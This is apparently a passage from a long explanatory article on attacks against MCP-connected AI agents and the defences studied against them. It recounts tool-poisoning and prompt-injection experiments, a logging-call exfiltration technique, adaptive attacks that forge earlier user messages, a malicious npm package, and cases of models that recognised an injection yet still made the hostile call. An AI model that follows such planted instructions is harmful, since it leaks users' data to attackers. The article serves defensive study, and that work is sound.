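| The agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the attacker's web server | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 2.8% |
| All successful attacks | 2,113 | 22.9% |

The headline rate of 22.9% is therefore about eight times the 2.8% rate of verified leaks, but 2.8% may understate the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the first row, the model called a tool on the hostile server. These tools were stubs that only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the model put in it. Some of these calls may have contained only the attacker's address, so the number that would have leaked data is unknown. In another 290 cases, the model read the planted file without sending anything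 out.

Attack success rates depended far more on the model than on the framework, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer, as the rate roughly doubled from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

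A model that rarely manages to call tools would look resistant, which may explain some of the low rates. Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule this out because they didn't measure how often each model completed the harmless task when no tool was poisoned.

Nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the one with no framework. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any planned defence:

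| Setup | Success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | The model still wrote the hostile calls, but the framework rarely completed those that would send data out |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked 250 combinations before the model ran |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code, which may bypass training on ordinary tool definitions |

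Without the 250 blocked combinations, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, in line with the nine. Its rule helped only against the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. Five of the other setups couldn't handle such clashes properly, so the researchers' own code merged the two lists and kept the hostile definition. The five setups' results for those scenarios therefore assume that the attacker's tool replaces the legitimate one, which might not happen in a real product.

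The close grouping also hides differences for particular models. Across the nine similar setups, the typical model's rate varied by 10.2 percentage points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 36.5. The choice of framework may therefore still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

A second complete run changed the overall rate by only 0.1 points, so chance isn't a serious concern. The attacks are a bigger limitation. All 45 are fixed and based largely on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and nobody adapted them after a refusal. Each test was a single request, so the study gives little evidence about long conversations. An attacker who studied one product could do better than these rates suggest.

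### Why an older benchmark reported 72.8%

MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, was the first systematic test of tool poisoning. It used 45 real MCP servers and 20 agents, and attacks on the most vulnerable agent succeeded 72.8% of the time. The closer comparison is with Amazon Nova Pro's 49.7%, because the 22.9% combines all models. The difference between 72.8% and 22.9% therefore doesn't show that attacks have become only a third as effective since then.

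Even those two figures measure different things. MCPTox counted a success when the model wrote the call the attacker wanted, without checking whether the call ran, while Shaikh and Montaruli counted one only if the agent sent the call. The models, tasks and attack texts also differed. MCPTox is best read as early evidence that poisoned definitions worked on many models.

### A logging call after the real work

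An attack may succeed more often when it looks like routine administration. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a hostile server a tool for saving logs and added a short instruction to the description of another tool on that server. The instruction had four parts: when to save a log, which tool to use, an official-sounding reason, and a warning not to skip the step. After finishing the user's task, the agent was supposed to send the log tool the user's request, the name of the legitimate server it had used, that server's response and the agent's own answer.

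The researchers tested four models on 555 requests across five honest servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's. Two of the 20 pairs of model and server produced no valid tool calls. In the other 18, the extra call occurred in 62.6% to 100% of runs. When it did, the log contained an average of 77% to 96% of the intended information. In 16 of the 18 pairs, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user would usually get the expected result. The other two pairs both involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on the mapping service Mapbox.

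The wording made a large difference. With GPT-4o on GitHub, naming the log tool and requiring its use worked in at most 12.4% of runs, while the best version of the full instruction worked in 66.8%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made the extra log call in 85% to 95% of runs in this study, but its overall rate in the Dynatrace study was 38.1%. One likely reason is that a request to keep a record looks more normal than a request to send a secret file to an unknown address, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

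The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Hu and colleagues tried only one configuration of each. The attack works only if the host lets the agent call the log tool without separate approval.

### Scanning definitions for attacks

A host or framework could inspect each description before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for commands combined with tool names or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions over 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions (7.2%). Every correct detection came from the check for commands combined with tool names or web addresses. The scanner missed some attacks because they used another language or were worded as a policy, and others because the hostile text wasn't in the description.

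Users connect many tools at once. At an error rate of 7.2%, someone with 58 tools would see about four false warnings and might learn to ignore them. Six of the nine false alarms came from honest advice to use a related tool instead, which helps a model choose correctly.

More sophisticated detectors had the same difficulty with the logging attack. One flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of 159 honest ones. Another, DataSentinel, classified all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o review the descriptions, it caught 11% of the poisoned ones. Honest descriptions also contain instructions about when and how to use a tool, so a description's wording alone can't show whether an instruction serves the user.

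### Does MCP itself make attacks more likely?

In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot claimed that MCP's design raises attack success by "23–41%" compared with equivalent tools that don't use MCP. They ran 847 attack cases with five servers and three models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). For the baseline, the agent called the same functions directly, with the same attack texts and a matching delay.

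| Type of attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Hostile text in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| A server sending its own prompt to the model | Not possible | 67.2% | None |

The "23–41%" is a range of percentage-point differences, not relative increases, and it leaves out the smallest difference. No weighting of the rows gives both published overall figures, 26.4% without MCP and 52.8% with it. The three baseline rates average 26.4%, but the matching MCP rates average 53.7%, or 57.1% if the last row is included.

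More basically, the paper doesn't show why MCP would have this effect. A model that calls functions directly also reads all their results in one stream of text, so if the text and the tools were the same in both conditions, the model should have behaved much the same. The gap may come from how the MCP test presented the results, or from how differently the two setups handled several servers. Attributing the gap to the protocol would require a replication that publishes the model's exact input in both conditions.

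Parts of the protocol have also changed since. Maloyan and Namiot analysed an early version, in which servers declared their capabilities in an opening handshake and could send prompts to the host's model without first receiving a call. The July 2026 revision removed the handshake and lets a server request input only in its reply to a call. The 67.2% figure therefore describes an exchange that up-to-date clients no longer use in that form, although clients that support older revisions may still use it. The limit on when servers can request input doesn't affect the largest measured difference, because text from every server still ends up in the same conversation.

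### How a hostile server gets in

To get into a user's host, an attacker has to get someone to install or connect a server. They can publish a package whose name is one letter away from a popular one, take over a component that many servers depend on, write a tutorial that links to their own code, or list the server in a registry. Maloyan and Namiot read 127 installation guides and found that 73% had instructions to download and run code directly from a GitHub address without checking it for tampering.

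MCP registries don't always keep out malicious servers. The security firm OX Security submitted a malicious trial entry to 11 registries, and nine accepted it, according to its April 2026 report *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. This test shows how weak the checks were, but it doesn't measure how many listed servers are hostile.

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a malicious package on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, but the company Postmark didn't make it. Early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

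The attack involved no prompt injection, so even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would have leaked every email. The tool's definition could stay the same, the model did what the user asked, and an approval prompt would have shown the correct recipient and text. Only someone who read the new code or watched the server's outgoing traffic could have noticed the leak.

Updates are an effective route for attackers because users have already decided to install the tool. A launch command that doesn't name a version may fetch the newest release without the user's approval. Pinning the version prevents this but also delays security fixes. Users can't pin the version of a remote server, because its operator can replace the code at any time.

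### Local servers and the commands that start them

To use a server on the user's own computer, the host needs a command that starts it. The settings for a local calendar server might look like this:

```json
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["calendar_server.py"]
}
```

The host runs this command with the user's permissions and then communicates directly with the program it starts, an arrangement called stdio. MCP's official developer kits don't check that the command starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, such as deleting files, the host reports a failed connection, but only after the command has run.

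OX Security found products that let people other than the computer's owner supply the command. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications that IBM owns, gave visitors access to the settings for this command without a login, and over 915 copies were reachable on the internet. Letta AI's interface offered only remote servers, but the company's computers also accepted local commands from anyone who edited the request. The agent in the code editor Windsurf could change its own settings file, so hostile text from a website could lead it to add a command, which ran without any further action by the user.

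OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and published a list of ten flaws, three of which it marked as patched. It also says that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a security blog post, notes that this figure is an estimate and that the number found on the public internet was 7,374.

In January 2026, OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their code. By then it had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, so it was no longer the only party that could act.

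Anthropic's reply is reasonable when people edit the settings on their own computers, because starting a program is the purpose of the feature. It doesn't fit LangFlow or Letta AI, where one person supplied the command and someone else's computer ran it. In the Windsurf case, the user never saw the change, so they couldn't give explicit permission.

OX Security's proposed fixes are also weaker than it suggests. It wanted the kits either to allow only commands from a fixed list or to make developers turn on an option labelled unsafe. But its own researchers got past such a list in Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, because one of the permitted programs could run any other command. A list would have to restrict the programs' arguments too. The label wouldn't block anything, but it would have alerted developers who didn't realize they were letting strangers run commands.

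### Honest servers that anyone can use

An attacker can also exploit a legitimate server if it accepts calls from anybody. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material for security testers, points out that an MCP server answers any program that sends a valid request, not just AI assistants. Leaving a tool out of some users' lists doesn't by itself stop them from calling it.

In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) recorded this kind of fault in an MCP server for WhatsApp. Part of the server listened for requests on the user's computer without checking who sent them, so another program on that computer could send messages as the user or copy files out without deceiving a model. Version 0.2.1 fixed the fault. The NSA describes a similar fault in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, where crafted messages could run an attacker's code until version 0.14.1.

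### Five reports and five refusals

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model. They filed five security reports with four organizations, which rejected all five.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | It passes on server text without verifying it | The library should pass on the text exactly as it arrives |
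| LangChain | It skips schema checks for MCP tools | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation calls servers trusted |
| The MCP developer kit | A definition can change after approval | Hosts should review tool calls, because an attacker controls any notice of a change |
| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned descriptions reach the model | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them |

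The client receives the new definition, so it can compare that with the old one without the server's help. This matters because, as the kit's maintainers rightly say, a hostile server won't announce its changes. Reviewing calls in the host is also useful, though the WhatsApp prompt shows that a poor review reveals little.

Microsoft and deepset assume the developer trusts every server. This assumption makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but not for a user who picks one from a registry that accepts almost anything. deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

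LangChain has a good reason not to rewrite tool descriptions, because changing them could break legitimate tools. That reason doesn't apply to the second report. A framework can check whether an argument is a date or a number without judging anyone's intentions, and it can do so more reliably than a model.

Each organization can point to another that is better placed to act, and Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody accepts responsibility. They also note that no model maker guarantees a level of resistance to these attacks. A developer who relies on a model's resistance could lose it when the model changes.

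### What each layer could check

The companies involved have access to different information, so no single one could catch every attack.

| Layer | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry or package store | Who published the server, and the code of each release | Changes on a remote server |
| Client or framework | Duplicate names, invalid arguments and changed definitions | A tool that was hostile from the start |
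| Model | Whether an instruction fits the user's request | Instructions that look like routine administration |
| Host | Which company will receive data, and where that data came from | What a server does with data it needed for the task |
| Service that holds the data | Whether the token allows this operation and recipient | Whether the user wanted it |

In the WhatsApp case, the client could have compared the two descriptions of the fact tool, and the host could have checked the new recipient against the user's request. In the logging attack, the definition may be hostile from the start, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the attack. The host could still detect that a GitHub response was about to go to an unrelated server. For postmark-mcp, the registry was the best place to check, because the hostile line was in the published code.

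Comparing definitions needs no model and takes almost no time, but each alert takes some of the user's attention. A user with twelve servers that each changed one definition a month would see 144 alerts a year, nearly all about harmless updates. An employer could have one specialist review these changes for all its staff, but a person at home would have to judge them alone and may not know what a suspicious change looks like.

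## How to limit the harm while keeping access easy

A host can limit the damage from a hostile email or tool without asking the user about every call. It can apply controls at seven points, but no single control is enough.

| Where the defence acts | Example | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Offer only the tools a request needs | Calls to any other tool | Misuse of the tools that remain | Some requests need a tool the host left out |
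| Model | Training and injection detectors | Most familiar attacks | Plausible false claims | Some false alarms |
| Plan | Fix the steps before reading outside text | Steps an attacker tries to add | False values in the planned steps | Requests whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| Data flow | Track where each value may go | Private data going to the wrong company | Leaks outside the tracked calls | Labels for all data, and some blocked work |
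| Each call | Compare the arguments with written rules | A bill over the limit | Harmful calls that fit the rules | Someone must write the rules |
| Execution environment | Sandboxes and lists of permitted addresses | Hidden file access and unknown destinations | Leaks through permitted destinations | Setup, and tools that stop working |
| Record | Logs that join calls across services | Nothing at the time, but it speeds up repair | Harm that nobody looks for | Another store of private data |

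### Fewer tools, and safer combinations

With a defence called Tool Filter, the model chooses the tools a request needs before it reads any outside text, and the host hides the rest. The invoice request doesn't involve sending mail, so the host would hide the mail tool and the agent couldn't forward old invoices to a thief. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested the filter on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack chat applications. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 20 against one with the filter. The filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task also needs.

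The host can also pin tool definitions, which means that if a tool's definition changes, the host suspends the tool until someone reviews the change. This would have interrupted the WhatsApp attack, but the user can't use the tool during the review, even if the update only corrected a spelling mistake.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, applies to combinations of tools. Within one session, an agent may have any two of these properties without supervision:

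- It processes text that an attacker may have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or pass another reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, but the host could split its work by having one session read the email and a fresh session create the bill. The host should pass only the amount and the date between them, in a fixed format, because a free-text summary could carry the thief's paragraph into the second session.

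Willison objected that the first and third properties can cause harm together even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can edit a public website could damage that site without access to any secrets. The rule also relies on human approval for the riskiest combination, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The rule is useful for deciding which tools to separate, but it doesn't prove that any two properties are safe together.

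A host can also vet tools before it offers them. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested this with eight benign tools and eight malicious copies that kept the original descriptions. Their system gathers evidence about each tool in four stages, then applies written rules to reject, restrict or admit it.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Honest tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
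| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Also its effects in a trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Also its source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The descriptions alone didn't help, because the malicious tools had the same descriptions as the legitimate ones. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate administrative tools, and the rules rejected two of those tools. The rules restricted every legitimate tool they admitted, so even the best result would add some friction for users. Sixteen tools are also too few to predict error rates for a public registry.

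### Why training and detectors can't guarantee safety

The best current models resist nearly all fixed attacks, but this resistance is a learned tendency and can fail. A detector can flag suspicious wording but often can't determine whether an ordinary sentence is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that someone had already authorized the user's assistant to reply or merely invited a reply. Two versions of Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These detectors look for attempts to override a model's instructions, and the emails contained none. The low scores therefore show a gap in the detectors' coverage and don't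 measure how well they do their intended job.

The study also included Meta's SecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training against prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary and the email claimed authority, ordinary Llama sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. On a separate set of 4,300 attacks written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the user had asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. These results show that a model can resist familiar attacks and still act without permission, but they cover only one training method on one older model, so they don't show that such training generally backfires.

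### Must agents always be vulnerable?

Suppose the builder's email says that Dana has approved sending last year's invoices to a surveyor. In one case Dana really did approve this, and in the other a thief made it up. If the agent has exactly the same information in both cases, it must send the invoices with the same probability, *p*. Its two possible errors then add up to one:

> chance of obeying the thief + chance of refusing the honest request = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

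At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. For example, an agent that always refuses is safe from the thief but also refuses every honest request of this kind.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof is correct, but it applies only when the agent can't distinguish the two cases, and they acknowledge that such pairs may not exist in every deployment. If the host asks Dana through the team chat, the cases are no longer identical. The researchers argue, plausibly, that attackers can always invent new contexts while each method of verification covers only some claims, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

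The same limit applies to a human assistant with the same information. It also isn't clear from the argument how often these cases occur. If one email in 200 contained a claim that only the user could verify, an agent that handled 20 emails a day would need to ask about one every ten working days. That would be a small burden if the user were nearby. The problem is much bigger for an agent that has to work alone, because it must either act on claims it can't verify or leave some legitimate work undone.

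### Attackers who learn from each refusal

To test an attacker that adapts, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another copy of the model acting as an email assistant. The user hadn't authorized any replies. After each failure, a judge model explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again. Each of the three series allowed up to 15 attempts.

The attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as a real instruction. The best emails, unchanged, also succeeded against three other models: Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

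These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to act without asking the user when it judged an action appropriate. Any email the assistant sent counted as a successful attack, even if it contained no secrets. The host had also given the assistant a tool for sending email, although the user wanted only a summary. Removing that tool would have stopped all these attacks, however persuasive the attacker's emails were.

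Clear instructions still help. In another test, a colleague's email contained a request the user had authorized and an unauthorized request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Adding this instruction takes little effort, but software should enforce the same limit because models don't always follow it.

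### Fixing the plan first: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. For the invoice, the planning model might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```python
email = find_mail("builder's invoice")
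details = read_details(email, ["supplier", "amount", "due_date"])
save_file(email.attachment)
create_bill(details.supplier, details.amount, details.due_date)
create_event("Builder's invoice due", details.due_date)
dana = find_member("Dana")
send_message(dana, details.amount, details.due_date)
```

The request then proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool definitions. It hasn't seen the email.
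2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the supplier, the amount and the due date. The interpreter tags these values as coming from the builder's email.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the values and their tags against a policy. The policy might allow details from this email to go into a bill or to a team member, but not to an outside address.

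If the email contains the thief's paragraph, it may mislead the second model, but that model can't add a line to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches this model can only change the value of a variable. The thief could still turn $4,200 into $42,000, so amounts and recipients need to be checked even when the plan is fixed.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. However, AgentDojo's standard attacks weren't designed to defeat CaMeL, which came later. CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as Python's error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for security, which would make plans easier to analyse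 but require developers to learn another language.

### Labels on every value: FIDES

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what the agent may do. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may read it. If the user and Dana may read one document, and the user and the builder may read another, only the user may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

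FIDES lets the model plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. The user's request is trusted, so the planning model can read it and call the mail tool.
2. The email's text is untrusted. FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a separate model without tools to extract the invoice details. FIDES stores the answer in another variable with the same labels as the email.
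4. The planning model requests the bill and the message to Dana, and refers to the details by the variable's name. FIDES inserts the actual values just before each call.

FIDES can apply two kinds of rule before step 4. The first requires the decision to make a call to come from trusted text. Both calls pass this rule because the user asked for them and the planning model never read the email. The second requires everyone who receives the data to be allowed to read it. If only the builder and the user may read the email, this rule blocks both calls, although the user requested them. The host could treat the user's request as permission to share the details, or it could ask the user. Requiring trusted arguments as well would prevent the false $42,000 but also block the real $4,200.

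On the AgentDojo benchmark, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with its rules turned off, about as many as against the simple tool filter. Separating the models helped, but the rules were needed to stop the remaining attacks. Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks when the rules were on, after correcting the benchmark's scoring by hand.

The researchers got that zero after marking as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a real company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will appear. FIDES also tracks only direct copying, so an outsider who can see which calls an agent makes might still work out something private.

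The rules also prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. These are the completion rates with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Application | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four applications, the average share of tasks completed fell from 84% with no rules to 50% with FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES beat an ordinary agent under the same rules by eight points, but a user who has no rules today would notice the 34-point loss. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, another model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models may do better still, but measuring the improvement would require repeating the test.

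### When the next step depends on the data

An agent can't fully plan some requests in advance. "Finish today's jobs from my to-do list" could require any tool, depending on the list. "Do whatever the builder's email asks" deliberately gives an outsider control. In AgentDojo, the right steps depended on what the agent read for only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but for about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. This helps explain why the rules lowered performance so much in banking and Slack.

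A system can handle some of these requests by limiting what the planner learns. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting if any of three emails requests one. With FIDES, the separate model reads the emails and returns only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the planner asks for the meeting details in a fixed format and passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar but couldn't make the planner choose an unrelated tool.

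Hiding text from an agent can also lead to careless decisions. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were in hidden variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the description, which it needed to make that judgment. The change still followed the rules because no untrusted text had influenced it.

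### Permissions that can only shrink: ChainCaps

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, place a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy gives each piece of data a list of permitted destinations, and combined data may go only to destinations on every list. For example:

| Data | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Builder's invoice | User's screen, accounts, calendar, team chat |
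| Salary file | User's screen |
| Summary of both | User's screen |

The agent can't regain permission by summarizing the salary file or passing it through another tool. Each tool can shorten the list further but can't extend it. When the user wants to share restricted data, the system can issue a signed, single-use permission for that transfer.

The researchers ran 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary tasks three times each on five models. Without the proxy, between 25.2% and 67.8% of attacks succeeded. With it, between 0% and 4.8% did, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. The proxy also blocked all 14 attacks in an exercise where attackers adapted to it, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

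Most of the remaining failures happened where the proxy couldn't track the data. For instance, an agent could write a script and run it later, or pass data between commands on the user's computer. The proxy also can't detect which parts of the model's input influenced an answer, so it restricts everything the model writes after reading a restricted file. On a set of harder ordinary tasks, this caused false alarms 45% of the time, or 20% when the proxy reset its restrictions between tasks.

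Manifests, which describe where data may go, mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and allowed all the ordinary work. Those written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive ones blocked only 27.3%, and the agent completed half of the ordinary tasks. A product that leaves users to write their own manifests could therefore be unsafe and annoying to use.

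The researchers report that ChainCaps blocked far more attacks than FIDES did. However, they replayed recorded calls through a simplified model of FIDES's labels instead of running FIDES itself, so the comparison doesn't show which complete system is better.

### Checking each call

A gateway is a checkpoint between many agents and many servers, where an employer can apply the same rules to all its staff. These rules need to cover more than tool names. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the example of an agent using a permitted transfer tool for an amount over the limit.

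Besides vetting tools, ToolGuardian checks individual calls against rules that take into account the task, the tool's observed effects and earlier calls. In one example, a database search and an update to a GitHub project are acceptable on their own, but the rules block the update if it would send the database's records outside.

Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, 12 with one call and eight with several. They applied the same policy with logical rules, ordinary Python code and a language model, and all three made the right decision every time. Without the rules about combinations of calls, the Python version got all 12 single calls right but allowed four dangerous sequences. The language model made five mistakes when the researchers removed its explicit rules. The perfect scores are weak evidence of real-world safety, because the researchers designed the scenarios together with the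 rules. The failures are more informative, because they show that checking calls one at a time isn't enough.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On a benchmark with five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. When the system explained each refusal to the agent, task success didn't change significantly. Explaining refusals can therefore reduce friction, because the agent can correct a call without involving the user. The system enforced the written policy in this test, but the policy itself could still be wrong.

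A gateway adds little delay. ChainCaps added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The larger burdens are writing the rules and protecting a machine that can read everybody's calls. The NSA warned in May 2026 that security proxies designed for MCP were still immature, and advised caution when using them to handle sensitive data.

### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A malicious local tool can read the user's files without manipulating the model, so the host should run local tools in a sandbox. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying it access to files and internal networks it doesn't need. A receipt scanner, for example, might be allowed to open only one folder. To scan a receipt stored elsewhere, the user would have to move it into that folder or grant access to another one.

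The host can't put the accounts company's remote server in a sandbox, because that company controls the computer. The host can only limit what it sends there. For private data, the NSA therefore prefers servers that an organization runs itself. This gives the organization more control over the data, but it has to maintain and update the server.

Outbound limits control which addresses a program can contact. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that permits specific web addresses and methods, or software that detects sensitive data as it leaves. The proxy would block the agent if it tried to contact an unknown address in the thief's email. These limits suit an invoice tool with one known destination much better than an agent that must browse the whole web.

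Data can still leak through permitted destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can send secrets in a plausible message. EchoLeak likewise used an approved Microsoft service to reach the attacker's site. An address filter therefore doesn't replace checks on recipients and content.

### Logs that follow the whole request

Logs can help someone stop a theft from being repeated, though they don't prevent the first one. The NSA recommends recording every model and tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where practical, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. It found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only basic operational details.

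If the bill is for $42,000, an investigator can use the request's trace identifier to find the email that prompted it and check whether the email contained that amount or the agent changed it. Without the identifier, they would have to match records from three companies by time, which is difficult when an agent handles several invoices at once.

Saving every argument in these logs would put the builder's name, the amount and the message text in another place that a thief could attack. The host can restrict access to the logs, delete old entries and store fingerprints of long documents instead of the text. A fingerprint can confirm that a document hasn't changed, but an investigator can't reconstruct the document from it. The company has to decide before an incident how much evidence it will need.

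### The NSA's advice and the gaps in current products

The NSA's other recommendations of May 2026 cover the whole path of a request:

- Choose maintained MCP projects, review their code and keep an internal registry of approved servers.
- Separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data.
- Check arguments for format, size, range and context, and block values of unclear origin.
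- Sign sensitive messages, and include an expiry time and protection against replay.
- Treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
- Keep an inventory of servers and their versions, install security fixes, and scan the network for servers that nobody approved.

The NSA's guidance is sound for an organization with security staff, but a person at home can't reasonably review server code or scan a network. For them, the assistant's maker would have to build most of the recommended controls into the host. The guidance also doesn't test how much protection each control adds, so readers can't tell from it which to adopt first.

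*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 types of attack with 13 existing defences across six layers, from the model to the registry. Coverage was strongest around tools and registries, and thinnest in the host and in the network connections between components. The researchers judged each defence's coverage from its design, without testing it against attacks, so the study can't show how well any product works.

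The gap in the host is more worrying. Ordinary web encryption already protects many network connections, even without a product made for MCP, but only the host has access to both the user's request and the calls to every service. A scanner can flag a suspicious tool before installation, but it can't detect later that a legitimate mail tool is about to send the wrong invoice.

### The invoice request, configured twice

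In an open configuration, the user connects all five services and allows every tool without prompts. In a limited one, the host works as follows:

- It offers only the seven tools that the request needs. The agent can read mail and look up team members, but can't read files, past bills, calendar entries or old chats.
- It fixes the plan before a separate model reads the email, and passes on only the supplier, the amount and the due date.
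- It can save the attachment without sharing it, create an event without guests, and send one chat message to Dana.
- It prepares the bill as a draft, then shows one prompt with the builder's name, the amount, Dana's full name and the exact message.
- It pins the tool definitions, limits outbound connections and records all the calls under one trace identifier.

The figures below are illustrative counts of the services the agent can read and the outlets through which data could reach another person. The counts are based on treating the accounts program as the user's own books.

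| | Open access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Services the agent can read | 5 | 2 (mail and the chat directory) |
| Outlets | 4 | 1 (the message to Dana) |
| Source-to-outlet paths | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Approval prompts | 0 | 1 |
| If the email asks for old invoices | The agent may send them to the thief | The agent has no tool for sending mail |
| If the email gives a false amount | The agent enters it | The user can catch it in the prompt |

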